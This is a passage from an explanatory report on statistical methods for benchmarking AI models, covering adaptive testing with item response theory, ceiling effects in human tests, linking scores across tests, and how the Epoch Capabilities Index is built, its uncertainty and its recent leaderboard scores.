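| 2 | b = 1, a = 1.5 | 32% | correct | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| 3 | b = 1.5, a = 1.5 | 32% | wrong | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 4 | b = 0.7, a = 1.2 | 53% | correct | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| 5 | b = 2, a = 1.5 | 19% | wrong | 0.92 | 0.57 |

At step 2, the program passes over the item with a difficulty of 0.5, even though it is close to the model's estimated ability of 0.49. The item's low discrimination limits its information to 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the item with a difficulty of 1. At step 5, the wrong answer lowers the estimate by only 0.09 because the model was already likely to fail such a hard item.

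After five answers, the standard error is still 0.57. To reduce it to 0.3, a common limit, the test needs a total information of 11.1, including 1 from the prior. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 provides at most 0.56, so the test needs at least 18 such items even if their difficulties match the model's ability. If every item is two units too easy, each provides only 0.10 and the test needs about 100. A strong model therefore gets a longer test when the bank lacks hard items, and eventually the bank runs out of items.

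An adaptive test reports an ability estimate, which IRT can convert into an expected percentage of correct answers on the whole bank. The share of correct answers on the test itself is not a usable score, because the program matches the questions to each model. With a well-stocked bank, a weak model and a strong model both pass roughly half of their questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of tests for an AI agent under development, warns that the pass rate on the chosen questions may not resemble the pass rate on the full benchmark.

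### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues report the most detailed test of this method on language models so far. They used the published answers of 102 models to calibrate six benchmarks, each on its own two-parameter scale: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They then tested six other models, from Pythia-2.8B to K2-65B, whose close relatives they had excluded from the calibration.

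Hofmann and colleagues mainly wanted to follow a model as it trains. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether the training is working. The study used 61 to 94 checkpoints of each model, for 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. It compared three ways of testing: percentage correct on random items, IRT ability on random items, and IRT ability on adaptively chosen items.

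They judged the results on three measures. For validity, they took pairs of benchmarks that test a similar skill, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU, used a model's result on one to predict its rank on the other, and recorded how many places the prediction was off. For variance, they added up the sizes of the score changes between consecutive checkpoints and divided the total by the net change over the whole run, so a steady rise gives a value of about 1. For saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores, which is 1 if the score rises at every step.

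| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Rank correlation with training progress (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
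| | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 10 items, the rank distance falls from 20.0 to 10.1. About 60% of that improvement comes from scoring random items with IRT, and the rest comes from choosing items adaptively. At 500 items, choosing them adaptively adds almost nothing to validity. It does account for most of the reduction in score variation. With 100 items, IRT scoring alone reduces the variation from 19.8 to 17.8, and choosing items adaptively as well reduces it to 6.1.

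Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A test of 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive test of the same length contained 0.01.

If resources allow, the alternative to adaptive testing is to run every item in a benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues found that plain accuracy on the full benchmarks gave a rank distance of 9.1 and a correlation with training progress of 0.85, slightly worse than the adaptive test with 500 items. Variation was much higher, at 23.8 compared with 4.9 for the adaptive test.

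That last comparison looks too favourable to the adaptive test. Full benchmarks also did worse than 500 random items, which scored 10.2, although more items should reduce noise. A likely reason is that the formula divides by the net change over training, so a benchmark on which a model barely improves can produce a value large enough to dominate the average. With 100 random items, the variation was 49.7 on MMLU and 3.8 on HellaSwag. The ordering of the three methods is more convincing than the exact size of the gaps.

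### Recovering differences that the average hides

HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, is the clearest case of adaptive testing detecting improvement after scores on random items level off. Hofmann and colleagues tracked OLMo2-7B through training using 500 items. During the last 30% of training, the model's percentage correct on random items fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on adaptive items kept rising. Over the whole run, the rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.91 with random items and 0.99 with adaptive ones.

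An adaptive test can measure a model more precisely without adding harder questions, by giving it more of the questions that it might get either right or wrong. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly on four fifths of the items in a large bank and a 50% chance on the rest, and that all items have a discrimination of 1. A random sample of 500 items contains about 100 of the 50% items, and its total information is about 33. An adaptive test can use 50% items for all 500, which raises the information to 125 and roughly halves the standard error, so smaller improvements can be detected.

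Choosing items adaptively helps only while the bank still contains some that the model might fail. A model better than all those used to calibrate the bank soon reaches items that none of them solved. The program can't rank these items by difficulty, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly recalibrating the bank with newer models.

Adaptive testing therefore makes full use of the range of difficulty in an existing question bank but doesn't extend it. The study's evidence on saturation comes from checkpoints of single models, which should improve as they train. The study didn't test the different task of separating the best models of competing developers.

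### Does item response theory add noise?

A year earlier, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that IRT makes comparisons between language models less reliable. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random numbers used to initialise them. A good test should give these models similar scores. On all 10,042 HellaSwag items, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 percentage points. On the 100 items selected by tinyBenchmarks, an IRT-based method, it was 2.06 points, or 2.42 with the method's more elaborate scoring. The rank correlation between training progress and score fell from 0.99 on the full set to 0.84 on the selected items, or 0.80 with the more elaborate scoring.

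Much of this increase probably comes from the shorter test. If the twins' answers differ independently from item to item, cutting a test from 10,042 items to 100 should raise the standard deviation about tenfold, from 0.21 to 2.1. The experiment compared 100 selected items with the full benchmark, so it doesn't show that the selected items were noisier than 100 random ones.

Hofmann and colleagues compared the tinyBenchmarks selection with random items, and the results partly support the objection. With 100 items per benchmark, variation was 30.5 for the tinyBenchmarks selection, 19.8 for random items and 6.1 for adaptive ones. They conclude that the noise comes from giving every model the same small selection, and that IRT reduces noise when the selection adapts to the model. The evidence fits that conclusion, although they measured fluctuations within training runs and did not repeat the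 experiment with near-identical models.

Another part of the objection also applies to adaptive tests. Madaan and colleagues held back the 14 best of 70 models and calculated each item's discrimination separately for the weaker and stronger groups. Items that discriminated well among the weaker models often failed to do so among the stronger ones. Some other items showed no discrimination in the weaker group, because every model there failed them, but did discriminate among the stronger models. When the researchers split the models at random, the two sets of estimates agreed better. A program that relies on old estimates may therefore choose the wrong items for a new, stronger model.

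### ATLAS: calibration on thousands of models

Li, Tang and colleagues tested ATLAS, an adaptive system, with a much larger calibration sample in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026). They took more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard, calibrated five benchmarks on 90% of them, and tested the system on the other 10%. They first discarded items that more than 95% of models solved and items that barely correlated with the total score.

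ATLAS uses the three-parameter model. At each step it picks at random from the five most informative questions, so that models don't all get the same few. It gives each model between 30 and 500 questions and stops once the standard error falls to a limit of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

The researchers compared the ability estimate from each short test with the estimate from the whole bank. On HellaSwag, whose bank had 5,600 items, ATLAS needed 41 items on average at the strictest limit. Its mean absolute error was 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, it needed 70 items and its advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.155 compared with 0.167 for 100 random items.

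The gain also looks smaller when ability is converted back into a percentage. On HellaSwag, 41 adaptive items estimated the full-bank percentage to within 2.0 points on average, and 100 random items to within 2.4 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, 100 random items were slightly more accurate than 48 adaptive ones, with an error of 2.1 points against 2.3. A longer random sample is therefore a reasonable alternative for someone who wants only the usual leaderboard score.

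ATLAS also seems less precise than its standard errors imply. If errors are normally distributed, a standard error of 0.1 corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 0.08, but the error on HellaSwag was nearly twice that. Some of the excess may come from tests that reached the 500-item limit, or from the different formula the researchers used for the whole-bank estimates. Inflated discrimination estimates could also contribute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that items selected for high discrimination lose much of it in a new sample, and an adaptive program selects for high discrimination.

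Li and colleagues argue that ability scores are better than percentages, and their evidence is fairly good. They split each benchmark in half at random and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 for percentages and 0.981 for abilities. On HellaSwag, percentages already reached 0.994, which left little room for improvement. They report that up to 31% of models moved more than 10 places when ranked by ability, but a move of that size is minor among more than 3,000 models.

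Their test on newer models is the most direct evidence on whether such a system can last. They calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and applied it to 322 later ones. The calibration still worked, but at the strictest limit its mean error was 0.126, about 50% higher than the 0.084 when old and new models were mixed at random. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that methods based on earlier models' answers may lose their advantage after a large improvement in performance, and that random sampling can remain competitive.

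The survey also describes practical drawbacks. Questions in a fixed test can be run in parallel, while an adaptive test has to wait for each answer, or batch of answers, before choosing what to ask next. Different models also get different sequences of questions from the bank, so reproducing a result requires a complete log.

Whether adaptive testing is worth these drawbacks depends partly on the benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* measured how much discrimination varies between items in several safety tests, dividing the standard deviation by the mean. The ratio was 0.97 for WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and 0.46 for SimpleSafety. Adaptive choice should help more on WMDP-Bio, where a few items discriminate much better than the rest, than on SimpleSafety, where most items discriminate about equally well.

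### A medical test calibrated on students

All of the systems above calibrate their questions on earlier AI models. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses medical students instead. Its bank contains 2,815 unpublished multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam, calibrated on more than 40,000 students in their fourth or fifth year. This gives stable item parameters without needing responses from thousands of AI models, and the scale doesn't shift when a new generation of models arrives.

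Thirty-eight models each took the full bank and a separate adaptive test, which stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached 0.3. The adaptive tests used 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the bank, and took about 8 minutes instead of nearly 7 hours. Their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, with a root mean square error of 0.150. Tests of the same lengths with randomly chosen questions had an error of 0.174. The estimated abilities also correlated at about 0.83 with scores on 141 open-ended medical questions, so they reflect more than skill at multiple choice.

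The adaptive test reportedly ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, but this result is doubtful. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to clear gaps between the models, though in their own results 20 of the 37 neighbouring pairs differ by 0.05 or less on the full bank. With independent errors of about 0.15 per model, roughly eight of those pairs should have swapped order, and none did. The correlation and the average error are more reliable guides to the method's precision than the ranking.

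The bank was also too easy for the best models. Its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while o1, the top model, had an ability of 2.25 on the full bank. The adaptive test gave 73 questions to o1 and 23 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose ability was close to the middle of the bank. On the adaptive test, o1 answered 90.4% of questions correctly, almost the same as its 90.7% on the full bank. With enough hard questions, its adaptive pass rate would have been closer to 50%. A high pass rate in an adaptive test is therefore a warning that the bank has too few hard questions for the model, even when the standard error looks acceptable.

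### Ceilings in adaptive tests for people

Health researchers had the same problem well before AI researchers did. The US National Institutes of Health funded PROMIS, a set of questionnaires in which patients describe their own health. Its physical function bank asks how much difficulty people have with activities such as climbing stairs, and a program can choose the questions adaptively. *Development and assessment of floor and ceiling items* (Bruce, Fries and colleagues, 2013) compared the ranges, in standard deviations from the population average, over which several questionnaires reach 90% reliability.

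| Questionnaire | Lowest level measured reliably | Highest level measured reliably |
|---|---|---|
| HAQ, an older 20-item form | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| PROMIS, fixed 10-item form | −2.9 | 0.2 |
| PROMIS, fixed 20-item form | −4.5 | 0.2 |
| PROMIS, adaptive test with 10 items | −4.5 | 1.2 |

Choosing questions adaptively raised the ceiling by one standard deviation over the fixed PROMIS forms. If physical function is normally distributed, the share of people above the ceiling falls from about 42% to 12%. But a ceiling remained. *Improved responsiveness and reduced sample size requirements of PROMIS physical function scales* explains that the question bank lacked activities hard enough for people with above-average function. More than 20% of the arthritis patients in that study had the best possible score on the older HAQ.

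Whether a ceiling matters in practice depends on who takes the test. Gulledge, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *PHO 2019 Conference Abstracts*, studied 3,460 orthopaedic patients and found that at most 0.2% of those with knee or hip complaints got the highest or lowest possible score on the adaptive physical function test. These patients rarely approach the top of the scale. The study counted only people at the ends of the scale, and measurement usually becomes imprecise well before those points.

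To raise the PROMIS ceiling, Bruce and colleagues had to write harder questions and find people fit enough to try them. They collected 31 candidate questions, kept 26, and sent them to participants with no recorded disability and to members of an ultramarathon club. Of the 637 who replied, 41% said they would have much difficulty running 10 miles or could not do it at all. Only 8% gave that response to the hardest question on the fixed 10-item form, which asks about vigorous activities such as running or lifting heavy objects. The new questions were clearly harder, but the researchers still had to calibrate them before an adaptive test could use them.

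Harder questions may also stop measuring the same thing. In an earlier round with 90 ordinary respondents, 73% rated the question about running 10 miles as not important. *The expansion and validation of a new upper extremity item bank* describes a more serious difficulty with PROMIS questions about arms and hands. The researchers removed three high-ability tasks because they didn't fit the statistical model or depended too closely on other items. The highest score that the enlarged bank could measure precisely rose from 43 to 49, still just below the average of 50 (standard deviation 10). The researchers suggest that elite skills are more specialised, so being good at one is weaker evidence of being good at the others. Very hard tasks for AI models could have the same problem if each requires a different specialism.

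*An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* gave mathematically highly gifted children two intelligence tests, the widely used WISC-V and the adaptive AID 3. Both showed ceiling effects to a similar extent. On one arithmetic subtest, the children averaged 16.6 on a scale that ends at 19.

### Above-level testing

Psychologists who study gifted children avoid the ceiling by giving them a test made for older pupils. Since the 1970s, talent searches in the United States have given seventh-graders, aged about 12 or 13, the SAT, which is designed for high-school pupils. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the best-known project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. It began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, four of which it selected in this way. Many of these children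 would have got nearly the same top score on a test for their own age group, but the SAT could spread out their scores.

The extra range seems to measure real differences rather than noise. *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* reports that among intellectually precocious children, SAT scores at age 13 predicted achievements more than two decades later.

The test has to be hard enough. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, researchers gave ninth-graders a level of the Cognitive Abilities Test intended for able ninth-graders and average tenth-graders. On each part, some pupils still got perfect scores, though fewer than about 5% did. The researchers warn that even this small ceiling effect makes the correlations with later achievement look weaker than they are.

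Above-level testing works because a harder test already exists and older pupils have shown how hard its questions are. For the strongest AI models, there are no stronger models to take the place of older pupils. Human experts can do so only on tasks where they still do better than the models. The medical students in Zheng and colleagues' study no longer could, because the hardest question in the study's bank was 0.8 units below the best model's ability.

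## Linking scores across different tests and years

When AI models score near the maximum on a benchmark, the benchmark that replaces it usually has its own scale, so scores on the two can't be compared directly. Linking puts both tests on the same scale using items or test-takers they share. Adaptive testing doesn't remove the need for linking, because it can only compare items that are already on one scale.

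### Shared items and shared test-takers

School examiners mostly link tests by reusing some of last year's questions, called anchor items, in this year's test. Suppose analysts fit the Rasch model to each year's answers separately, setting the average ability of the test-takers to 0 each time. Suppose also that the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.4 in the old analysis and −0.3 in the new one. Since the items are the same, this year's test-takers must be 0.7 units stronger on average. Adding 0.7 to every ability and difficulty in the new analysis puts them on the old scale.

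In the two-parameter model, the size of the unit can differ as well as the zero point. The conversion is then

θ_old = A·θ_new + B.

A common method sets A to the standard deviation of the anchor difficulties in the old analysis divided by their standard deviation in the new one. It then chooses B so that the average anchor difficulties match.

AI evaluators more often link tests by giving them to the same models. Unlike a child, who learns between tests, a stored model stays the same, so evaluators can give it an old test and a new one years apart, provided its developer still makes it available.

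Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test and 70% on a new one, while model B takes only the new test and scores 75%. Treat each test as a set of Rasch items of equal difficulty. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives the distance between a model's ability and the test's difficulty as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers:

- Model A on the old test: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39
- Model A on the new test: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85
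- Model B on the new test: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

Model A's ability is the same on both tests, so the old test must be easier by 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 units. Model B's ability is therefore 1.10 + 0.54 = 1.64 units above the old test's difficulty, and its expected score on that test is 1 / (1 + e^−1.64), or about 84%.

Adding A's ten-point gap to B's score would give 85%, almost the same result, but adding it to a score of 95% on the new test would give an impossible 105% on the old one. For that score, the Rasch calculation gives 97%.

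The estimate of 84% is also quite uncertain. If each test has 100 items, the three distances have standard errors of 0.22 to 0.25, which combine to 0.40. The 95% interval for B's expected score on the old test is therefore 70% to 92%. With ten models like A linking the tests, it would be 76% to 89%, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from B's own score.

### What breaks a link

Anchor items are useful only if their difficulty stays the same. Item drift means an item becomes easier or harder for test-takers of the same ability. Suppose two tests share 20 anchor items, and four of them become two units easier because their answers have spread online. The anchors' average difficulty falls by 0.4 units, so an analyst who relies on them would overestimate every new model's ability by the same amount.

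Analysts can detect this kind of drift by comparing the anchors with each other, because the four items stand out against the 16 that didn't change. But if all the anchors drift equally, analysts can't distinguish the drift from a rise in ability.

A change of content can also distort a link. Suppose the new test contains much more programming than the old one, and model A is unusually good at programming. Without this strength, A might have scored 60% on the new test instead of 70%. The old test would then be 0.98 units easier than the new one, and B's expected score on the old test would be 89%. Using many different models as links helps because their strengths partly cancel out. It helps less if the models come from the same developer and share the same strengths.

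Errors also build up when no model has taken both the oldest and the newest test. Analysts then have to link the two through the tests in between, and a chain of four equally precise, independent links has twice the standard error of a single link. Testing more new models doesn't reduce this error because it shifts all their scores together.

### School grades and the 1986 reading results

Publishers of school tests have dealt with these problems for decades. Their vertical scales cover several grades, so a pupil's scores in grades 3 and 7 can show how much the pupil has learned. Tests for neighbouring grades share items, which link each test to the next from the lowest grade to the highest.

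On scales that span several grades, pupils seem to learn much less each year as they get older. *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions* (Bloom, Hill and colleagues, 2008) combined results from several national tests. Average reading scores rose by 0.97 standard deviations between grades 1 and 2, but only 0.06 between grades 11 and 12. Much of this slowdown is probably real, but reading tests for six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds measure somewhat different skills, so a single scale can't show how much of the slowdown is real.

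The statistical method also affects how fast pupils appear to learn. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, built eight vertical scales from the same Colorado reading tests, varying the response model, the linking method and the method of estimating ability. The pattern of growth depended on how far these choices stretched or shrank the scale. A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed also depends on the scale, because it assumes that a point represents the same improvement at the bottom as at the top.

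The best-known failure of a link in school testing occurred in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of what pupils know. Its results showed a sharp drop in reading scores between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds. The drop was too large to be plausible in two years, and 13-year-olds showed nothing similar. The survey's staff had used the same reading questions for the comparison in both years, but had changed their order, the time allowed and the other subjects in the booklet.

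In 1988 the staff looked for the cause by giving the 1984 version to one random group of pupils and the 1986 version to another. The groups should have been equally able, so any large gap between their scores had to come from the test. Beaton and Zwick (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, traced much of the apparent decline to changes in how pupils took the test. The survey's later trend reports leave out the 1986 reading results. Its staff kept a separate trend assessment with the old booklets and procedures so that they could modernise the main assessment without breaking the series.

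AI evaluators often change the equivalent of the booklet by using new prompts, tools or software. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU under one set-up and 48.8% under another, a difference of 0.61 units on the Rasch scale. If evaluators used this model to link two tests and the set-up changed between them, the error could be larger than the 0.54-unit difference in difficulty in the example above.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

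The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a linked scale for AI models called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index compares the difficulty of benchmarks wherever the same models have taken several of them. These shared models link the benchmarks, as in the example with models A and B.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and treated each benchmark as if it were a single item. Their formula for the expected score of a model is the two-parameter model with different letters:

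expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, so it has a different meaning from the discrimination of a single question. A benchmark with both very easy and very hard questions has a shallow slope, because scores keep rising over a wide range of capability.

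Ho and colleagues fitted all capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. To set the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

The published index now uses a Bayesian fit, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each number rather than a single best value, and the index reports their average and a 90% interval. The fit also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. A linear conversion then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two scores are fixed, so they have no error margins, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

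The fit uses no release dates, training costs or company names, so if newer models get higher estimates, it is because of their benchmark scores rather than an assumption of progress.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable score counts as 1, according to its *Included benchmarks*, which lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its main problem set, so the highest achievable score was about 57%. A model that scored 40% on it would therefore enter the fit at about 70%. If a model has several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, the fit uses its best score on each benchmark.

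### Steep and shallow benchmarks

The slopes show how long each benchmark can contribute to the index. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, so a model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML.

The table applies the formula to these published values. It also shows how precisely a single benchmark score could locate a model on the index. In Epoch AI's fit, the noise in a score is 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve at that point, αp(1 − p), gives an approximate standard error in index points:

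SE = 2σ / (α√(p(1 − p))).

The table assumes that σ is 0.1 for both benchmarks, the value at the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumptions.

| Index | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML | Standard error from ARC-AGI alone | Standard error from WeirdML alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72.4% | 59.1% | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 165 | 98.4% | 82.7% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 170 | 99.4% | 87.7% | 12.7 | 7.6 |
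| 174 | 99.8% | 90.8% | 19.2 | 8.6 |

As a model's index score rises from 165 to 170, its expected score rises by about 1 percentage point on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI was much better than WeirdML at distinguishing models near 150, but it can barely distinguish models at 170. WeirdML has stayed informative for longer, though it was never very precise. A test designer with a fixed number of questions has to choose between precision over a narrow range and coverage of a wide one, but the index can combine both kinds of test.

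Epoch AI points out that the index has no maximum, but in practice its headroom depends entirely on the benchmarks in it. The current fit includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model at 174 would be expected to score above 90% on both benchmarks in the table, so neither would count towards the four. If nobody adds harder benchmarks, the strongest models will eventually fail to qualify for the index.

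### New benchmarks look harder than they are

Harder benchmarks give scores room to rise again, but their difficulty is uncertain at first because nearly every model fails. Most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve relating capability to score, which doesn't show where the steep part begins. Ho and colleagues think this led their fit to somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

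Suppose a model at 160 solves one question in a new benchmark of 100, and a model at 165 solves two. The curve through both scores has a slope of 0.14 and a difficulty of 193. If the second model had solved three questions, the slope would be 0.22 and the difficulty 181. That one extra correct answer lowers the difficulty estimate by 12 points, nearly a year of progress at the recent rate. The full fit is less sensitive because it allows for noise and uses the slopes of other benchmarks.

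The mistake hardly affects the two models already tested, because both curves fit their scores. It has a larger effect on predictions of when models will master the benchmark, and on the index of the first model that does well on it. A score of 40% would correspond to an index of 190 on the first curve and 179 on the second. Such a model's index should therefore depend mainly on its other results until more models have scored well on the new benchmark.

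### Thin overlap between old and new models

The 1,324 scores in the 2025 paper covered only about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The gaps are not random, because developers rarely run the newest models on tests from 2019, and old models would score near zero on the newest tests. The index therefore connects early and recent models through a chain of models of intermediate ability and benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

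The uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores varies widely between models. In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9, with a 90% interval 3 points wide. LLaMA-65B, from early 2023, scored 109.7, with an interval of about 12 points. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a much weaker model from April 2023, had an interval of 39 points. Epoch AI computed these intervals by refitting the index to resampled data, a different method from the Bayesian fit.

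These intervals account only for the errors that the statistical model includes. Many of the old scores come from developers, who may report the tests on which their model did best. Companies can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, there is some evidence that developers of openly released models do this more, so the index may understate the gap between those models and closed ones. Epoch AI adds results from its own test runs and from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

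Scores produced by the same method are not always on the same scale. *Epoch AI*, a third-party profile of the organisation, reports that Anthropic has an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are private. The two sets of results overlap too little to link the scales well, so scores on Anthropic's version can't be compared directly with the public ones.

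### Scores that change after the model is finished

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. The table compares Epoch AI's September 2026 values with those from an early version of the index, which covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

| Model | Early version | 1 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 | −2.0 |
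| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 137.5 | +1.3 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| o4-mini | 143.5 | 146.4 | +2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

Kimi K2 was 1.4 points below GPT-4.1 in the early version and 3.0 points above it in September. New test results probably explain much of this shift, since the set of benchmarks changed as well as the fit. The early version listed each reasoning setting separately, and the table uses the best one for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whatever the cause, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models may not hold after the next refit.

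The choice of anchors also makes the highest scores move more. A model at 174 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than twice the 20 points between the two anchor models. If new results raised GPT-5's raw capability by 5% of the distance between the anchors and left the other models' unchanged, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition. Each unit of raw capability would then convert to fewer points, and the model at 174 would drop to about 172.

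Old scores therefore cannot safely be compared with new ones, even when both come from the same index. A comparison should use values from a single refit. Anyone quoting a score should give its date and preferably keep a copy of the underlying data.

### The current leaders

Among the leading models in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it. Their intervals overlap almost completely. Scores this close are weak evidence of the models' order, although the overlap alone doesn't rule out a reliable difference, because some errors, such as a slightly wrong unit, affect all four models alike.

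The top score has risen a long way since then. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which they noted was higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Epoch AI's trend line from September gives 168 for that week, and the record is at the upper edge of its 90% prediction interval, which runs from about 164 to 174.

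Changes in the scale may explain some of the 6-point gap between the record and the trend. The September data had GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* has it at 162. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. Differences of 1 or 2 points are too small to account for the whole gap, but they are large enough to matter.

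One of the main results from the index is the rate at which models have improved. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points per year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points per year. Epoch AI could not have measured this trend with a single benchmark, because none remained informative from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

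Ho and colleagues had found a similar change with the older fit. Their best estimate put the break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when they tested the method on simulated data without any acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The later data make a real acceleration more likely, though both analyses rely on the logistic curve to make points comparable across the scale. A different curve could stretch or shrink parts of that scale, as the choice of method did in the Colorado reading tests.

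A high score also has no fixed practical meaning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### One dimension or four?

Using a single index means assuming that all benchmarks measure the same underlying capability, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true but chose the assumption as the simplest approach. The formula works fairly well, explaining about 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

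The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In a newer example, Lee reports an overall index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind it overall but 3 points ahead in software engineering, so the overall ranking would put the two models in the wrong order for a company that wants a programming assistant.

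The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the index. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark's questions would get about twice the weight, even though no model's answers had changed. Similarly, including many mathematics tests could raise the scores of the models that are best at mathematics.

The single dimension fails much more clearly when people take the tests too. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups. Researchers therefore refitted the index in September 2026 with four abilities instead of one, and with human test-takers from average people to committees of experts. In simplified form, their expected score is

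c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)).

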